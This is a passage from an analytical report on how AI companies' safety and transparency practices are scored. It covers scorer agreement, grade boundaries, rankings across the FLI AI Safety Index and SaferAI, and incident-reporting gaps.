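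Public databases of AI incidents can't fill these gaps yet. Wei and Heim (2026) explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that these databases rely on voluntary submissions and often lack the details needed to learn from a case. Most of the top contributors to one leading database come from civil society, not the companies that hold the information. There is also no agreed definition of an incident, so one database may include near misses that another leaves out.

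Wei and Heim point to American aviation as a better example. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator, and people trust it partly because NASA can't punish airlines. A similar system for AI could collect the near misses and quick repairs that companies now have little reason to publish. It would be less useful for grading companies, because people report more freely when their reports can't count against them. Wei and Heim note that, for this reason, few reporting systems are meant for both learning and accountability.

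### What the Athens Roundtable finding rests on

Because so few cases are public, expert opinion carries more weight. In early 2026 the non-profit The Future Society published *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report from the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. One of the report's findings is that response capacity "exists on paper only".

The text under that heading is more careful. It says many organisations have incident plans that "often remain untested and disconnected from operational realities". Staff may be untrained, or may have trained so long ago that they have forgotten the procedures or the procedures are out of date. The report contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where emergency exercises are mandatory and routine.

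The finding rests on one closed session in London on 4 December 2025 with 36 experts from 12 countries, including some from governments, AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. They spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed to them. The Future Society transcribed, anonymised and analysed the discussion using a software platform, and it presents the results as ideas that gathered notable support, not as a consensus.

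Some of the participants probably knew how companies' incident plans work in practice, which outsiders rarely do, so their opinion deserves some weight. But the report doesn't name any company whose plan failed, or give drill counts or response times, so readers can't tell whether the critics had seen a plan fail. The report also covers organisations in general, including businesses that use AI systems made by others, so it may not describe the leading developers well.

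OpenAI had restored an earlier model for hundreds of millions of people seven months before the session, so the heading, taken literally, is wrong about at least one developer. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. The rollback dealt with a fault that users could see and that left staff time to work carefully, so it shows little about how OpenAI would handle a fault that is hard to see and spreads within minutes, the kind of emergency The Future Society has in mind.

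The report recommends that legislators require developers to demonstrate their response capacity before releasing a high-risk system, and that regulators run exercises to test it. Graders could use timed exercises to test every company on the same invented fault on the same day, which they can't do with real incidents.

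## How repeatable the scores are

In SaferAI's twelve-company study, Meta and Google DeepMind are one percentage point apart. A gap that small means little unless other scorers would reproduce it. Of the four indices, only the transparency index reports how often its scorers agreed.

### Agreement between scorers

For each edition of the transparency index, two team members independently scored every item for every company. They then discussed the items they had scored differently until they agreed.

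| Edition | Scores compared | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

These rates look better than they are, because two people who answered yes or no at random would often agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 if scorers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Stanford CRFM reported a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the items:

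(0.852 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.67

By the usual convention, this is "substantial" agreement, a good result for a checklist with one narrow question per item. Scoring the other indices requires much more judgment.

Companies can also change their scores by responding to them. In 2025 the team sent each company its initial scores and the reasons for them, and Wan and colleagues report that the final scores were 9.71 points higher on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company can therefore gain about as many points by arguing its case well, or by publishing missing information in time, as there were items on which the scorers first disagreed.

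SaferAI's twelve-company study, in which two researchers reviewed their colleagues' first scores, has no comparable figure. Stelling and colleagues write that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal", but this does not show how far apart the first scores were. A reviewer is also more likely to accept a score of 50% that comes with a reason than to arrive at it independently. However, the study publishes the reasons for its scores, so outsiders can rescore any criterion, which is more than the AI Safety Index allows.

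MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives some idea of how closely experts agree when they judge incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents, with the same instructions, and rated the severity of each type of harm and the risk level under the EU's AI Act. MIT measured their agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.31 for severity, which counts as "fair", and 0.56 for risk level.

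Ten incidents is a small sample, and MIT warns that reclassifying one can noticeably shift the results for the risk level. Still, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have to judge something close to severity when they grade a company's incident record. They must also weigh the company's response, eight other indicators and a much longer file, so they are unlikely to agree much better.

Clearer instructions may make the scores more repeatable. The MIT team was mainly testing whether language models could replace human reviewers, and four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After the team clarified the definitions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' joint answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The team wrote the clarifications using the same ten incidents, so the model might do worse on new ones.

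### What the averages reveal about the expert panel

Outsiders can't calculate how closely graders agree on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index because the individual grades are confidential, but they can infer a little from the published averages. The Summer 2025 edition reports domain scores to two decimal places, and xAI scored 0.23 for Existential Safety. With six graders, a D- worth 0.7 and an F worth 0, that average is possible only if two graders gave xAI a D- and four gave it an F. This is close agreement, though on a company near the bottom of the scale.

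In Information Sharing, the domain that includes incident reporting, all seven companies' averages fall exactly on a letter grade: 3.7, 3.0, 3.0, 2.3, 1.0, 1.0 and 0. Either everyone who graded the domain agreed on every company or, as seems more likely, only one person graded it. In the next edition, the Future of Life Institute required at least three grades for each domain score. The 2026 report gives domain results only as letters, so readers can no longer make this check.

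Even with three graders, one person has considerable influence. If one of three reviewers raises a company by a full letter in one domain, its overall score rises by:

1/3 × 1/6 ≈ 0.056 points

In the Winter 2025 edition, xAI was fourth with 1.17, Z.ai fifth with 1.12 and Meta sixth with 1.10. If one reviewer had judged one domain differently, Z.ai could have ranked ahead of xAI.

### Grade boundaries and rounding

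OpenAI scored 2.31 in Winter 2025 and 2.28 in Summer 2026. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the 0.03-point drop lowered its published grade from a C+ to a C. If one reviewer had graded OpenAI a letter higher in a domain with three graders, its score would have risen by almost three times the 0.02 points it needed to keep the C+. The lower grade therefore shouldn't be read as a decline in OpenAI's safety practices.

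The small net change also combines larger changes in opposite directions. OpenAI's grade fell from B to C+ in Risk Assessment, from C+ to C in Governance & Accountability and from B to B- in Information Sharing. It rose from C- to C in Current Harms and from D to D+ in Existential Safety.

The institute treats each letter's value as a minimum, so a company with 2.66 gets a C+ even though a B-, at 2.7, is much closer. If it rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B- on the 2026 scorecard, OpenAI would keep its C+, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. The minimum rule is reasonable, but two of the edition's most quotable findings, that no company did better than a C+ and that three failed, depend on it.

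Some letter grades are also inconsistent. The 2026 report gives OpenAI two conflicting grades, and the Summer 2025 report gives DeepSeek a D for Current Harms in its summary but a D- in the chapter on that domain. These errors don't affect the numerical scores, which are safer to compare.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The panel, the companies and the indicators all changed between editions.

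| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |

Before the first of these, Dylan Hadfield-Menell replaced Yoshua Bengio on the panel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh paused her work on it. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for Winter 2025. By Summer 2026, Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left and Robert Trager had joined. Only four people served on all three panels. Outsiders can't tell whether a newcomer is stricter than the person they replaced.

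For Winter 2025, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack because it could not repeat them on new models. It replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments and moved the lobbying indicator from the governance domain to Information Sharing. The indicators on incidents and military use followed in 2026.

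These changes affected how much correction counted toward the overall score, even where the relevant indicator stayed the same. Serious Incident Reporting was one of six indicators in Information Sharing in Summer 2025 and one of ten from Winter 2025. If reviewers weight indicators equally, its share of the overall score fell from 2.8% to 1.7%, even before the survey answers on emergency response moved to another domain.

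DeepSeek's scores show how hard it is to separate changes in practice from changes in measurement. The institute evaluated the same flagship model, R1, in both 2025 editions, but DeepSeek's score for Current Harms rose from 0.85 to 1.67. Between editions, the institute dropped some tests, including one that measured resistance to automated jailbreaking. Dropping that test probably helped DeepSeek, which had done especially badly in adversarial testing. Reviewers also praised Chinese companies for following binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, which is a real safeguard. The published scores don't show how much each factor contributed to the rise.

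### Did xAI get worse, or did the evidence?

The table gives overall scores for the three editions. An asterisk means that the company returned the institute's survey.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67* | 2.66* |
| OpenAI | 2.10* | 2.31* | 2.28* |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08* | 2.01* |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32* |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62* | 1.12* | 0.88* |
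| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23* | 1.17* | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it returned no survey. Google DeepMind and Meta both gained when they first returned one during this period, and Anthropic gained slightly. This looks like a reward for filling in the form, and to some extent it is, because returning the survey is itself one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. At equal weights that indicator is worth at most 0.07 points, while xAI lost 0.52.

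The missing answers could have lowered xAI's scores by more than that. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing policy, the subject of three of the four indicators in Governance & Accountability. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F in that domain and from a C to a D in Information Sharing. A company may stop answering questions about its whistleblowing policy without having changed it.

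But DeepSeek lost 0.55 points though its survey status didn't change, and Z.ai lost 0.24 though it returned the survey both times. Every company in the lower half of the table except Meta scored lower in 2026, so the new panel may have been stricter with weak companies. Some of xAI's loss may also reflect its conduct, since reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The scandal over Grok's sexualised images can explain only a small part of the fall. xAI already had an F for Current Harms in Winter 2025, with 0.57 points, and cutting that to zero would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1. A badly handled incident can hardly lower a company's grade in a domain where it is already near the bottom.

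xAI's rank is even less informative than its score. It would have fallen to fifth even if it had kept its 1.17 points, because Meta improved. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also overtook it because they lost fewer points than it did.

The institute could separate the two kinds of change by giving each new panel a few files from the previous edition, without the old grades. If the new panel graded DeepSeek's old file lower than the old panel had, at least part of the later fall in its grade would come from the graders.

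### Comparing the AI Safety Index with SaferAI

Five companies had scores from both organisations in July 2025. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It is calculated from the squared differences between each company's ranks on the two indices.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Rank | SaferAI | Rank | Difference | Squared |
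|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1 | 35% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 3 | 20% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 4 | 18% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5 | 22% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With n companies, the correlation is:

1 − (6 × sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.70

Chance alone would produce agreement this good about 12% of the time, because five companies can finish in only 120 different orders, and 14 of those give a correlation of 0.70 or more. The result is also sensitive to single swaps in the ranking. If Google DeepMind and Meta, which are two percentage points apart on SaferAI's scale, had swapped places there, the correlation would be 0.90, and if Google DeepMind and xAI had swapped instead, it would be 0.60.

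The two rankings weren't independent either. For the Summer 2025 edition, the institute gave its reviewers SaferAI's scores on each criterion for all five companies, as of 24 June. The reviewers then chose their own grades for the Safety Frameworks domain. If SaferAI had misread a framework, the mistake could have affected both indices.

For that domain alone, the correlation with SaferAI's ranking is 0.89, compared with 0.70 for the overall scores, even though the panel gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the same 1.5 points. Removing the domain from the overall scores leaves the five companies in the same order, so the correlation stays at 0.70. The shared material seems to have inflated agreement about frameworks but had little effect on the overall ranking.

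Two groups using much the same criteria disagreed about whether the framework Google DeepMind published in September was better than its predecessor. In Winter 2025, when the institute still used SaferAI's indicators, its reviewers raised the company's score for frameworks from 1.5 to 2.45, almost a full letter grade. SaferAI's own score for the company fell from 22% in June to 20% in the twelve-company study, which covered the new framework. The institute's reviewers praised the framework for covering manipulation and misalignment, while Stelling and colleagues marked it down for vaguer commitments.

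Repeating the calculation with the 2026 AI Safety Index and the twelve-company study gives a correlation of 0.90, because the two rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. The study scored older versions of some frameworks, including Anthropic's, so the two sets of scores aren't fully comparable. The correlation rose only because Meta overtook xAI in the 2026 index, for which Meta returned the survey and xAI did not, so the rise doesn't show that the two methods have become more alike.

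### Rescoring the same framework

A company's percentage could have changed between October 2024 and July 2025 even if its practices stayed the same, because SaferAI decided to count only the frameworks.

The June 2025 scores, which the institute reprinted in full, can be compared more closely with those in the appendix of the twelve-company study. Both sets cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's. SaferAI made smaller changes to its criteria between the two. For example, one criterion changed from whether a company defined risk thresholds for "most" risks to whether it defined them for "all" risks, and Anthropic's score on it fell from 90% to 50%.

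The governance scores were very stable, with Anthropic's unchanged on 19 of the 20 criteria and OpenAI's on 17. One of OpenAI's three changes looks like a corrected typo, since the earlier score was 1%, which isn't on SaferAI's scale. The risk identification scores were much less stable. Anthropic's score changed on five of the seven criteria that are directly comparable. Some rose and others fell, so many of the changes cancelled out, and its risk identification total moved only from 36% to 34%.

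This is a weaker test than two independent scorings, because SaferAI updated its ratings continuously and whoever revised them probably started from the old scores. It is still the only evidence from any of the four indices on how repeatable the scores for individual correction criteria are.

| Criterion | Anthropic, June 2025 | Anthropic, later study | OpenAI, June 2025 | OpenAI, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
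| Halting and withdrawal | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Monitoring of safeguards (method) | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Escalation | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| New risks after release (two criteria, averaged) | Not scored | 5% | Not scored | 10% |

Both companies' scores for monitoring doubled although neither had changed its framework. The wording of the criterion barely changed, so SaferAI probably became more generous in applying it. The increase added only half a percentage point to each total, but about six points to the score for the five correction criteria calculated earlier, where Anthropic had 48%. The main text of the study gives different figures for two of the four halting and escalation scores, so these are less stable than they appear.

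Outsiders can't tell how repeatable the correction scores in the other indices are. The AI Safety Index has graded its incident indicator only once, as part of a larger domain. The transparency index has 11 items related to correction, and its two scorers would have differed on about one of them per company if their disagreements were spread evenly across all items. They probably weren't, because it is easier to see whether a company publishes a change log than whether it has adequately described how it enforces its rules. Wan and colleagues have both sets of scores and could settle this by publishing the agreement rate for each item.
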